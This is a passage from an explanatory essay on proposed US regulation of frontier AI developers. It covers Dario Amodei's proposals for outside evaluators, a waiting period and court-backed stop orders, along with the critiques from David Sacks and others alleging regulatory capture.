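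Developers would also have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. For countries outside the law's reach, Amodei would keep export controls on chips and limit China's remote access to data centres.

The change is partly a matter of timing, since Anthropic said in 2024 that stricter rules might make sense within a few years. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei favoured transparency laws while the risks were too unclear for precise regulation, but thought these laws were no longer enough after an early version of Mythos disrupted cybersecurity around the world. His view of liability has changed more. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei disagreeing with people who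 think liability alone can ensure safety, and asking for regulation as well.

Anthropic would also require more procedure for a stop order than Lutnick used. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said a draft bill it had circulated was meant to have the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. These requirements would make arbitrary orders less likely, but a court might be too slow in an emergency.

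A waiting period for every frontier developer would make rushing less rewarding, because a company that finished its model early couldn't immediately use it to pull further ahead. But it would also increase the incentive to cheat, since a company that secretly used its new model would gain two or three months on rivals that waited. Outsiders would see few traces of this use, so the rule depends heavily on the evaluators inside the company.

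The blogger thezvi doubts that the proposed tests and audits have enough "teeth", and complains that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping another for its real decisions. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, said "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

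### The charge of regulatory capture

When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told them to "go ahead", since their companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. He wrote that insisting on regulation first would look like a bid for regulatory capture. He also argued that product liability already gives the companies a strong reason to be careful. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post.

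In Tan's model of a race, a developer that waits still suffers if its rival deploys an unsafe system, so Sacks's advice is not enough when one company's restraint cannot prevent the disaster. Product liability is also a weak threat to a company that could not pay the damages it would owe.

The suspicion of self-interest is harder to dismiss. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies while established ones could afford it. It also questions the independence of METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture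 as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

The framework Anthropic published in June would exempt small companies. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This exemption largely answers the complaint about costs, but not the one about evaluators. Regulatory capture is also more dangerous when regulators can block a model than when they can only fine its developer. An established company would gain almost nothing from a $1 million fine on a rival, but a three-month delay to the rival's model could be worth billions to it.

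Sacks had also objected in August that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He thought it would handicap American companies because China would not adopt the same constraints. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The objection about China is stronger, because blocking an American model does not stop a Chinese one. How much this matters depends on how large the American lead is and whether chip controls can preserve it.

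Congress might not create a power to block models soon. Trump opposes binding AI regulation and could veto a bill. Wiblin points out that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Without a new law, federal officials who wanted to stop a dangerous model would probably have to stretch an existing power, as Lutnick did in June.
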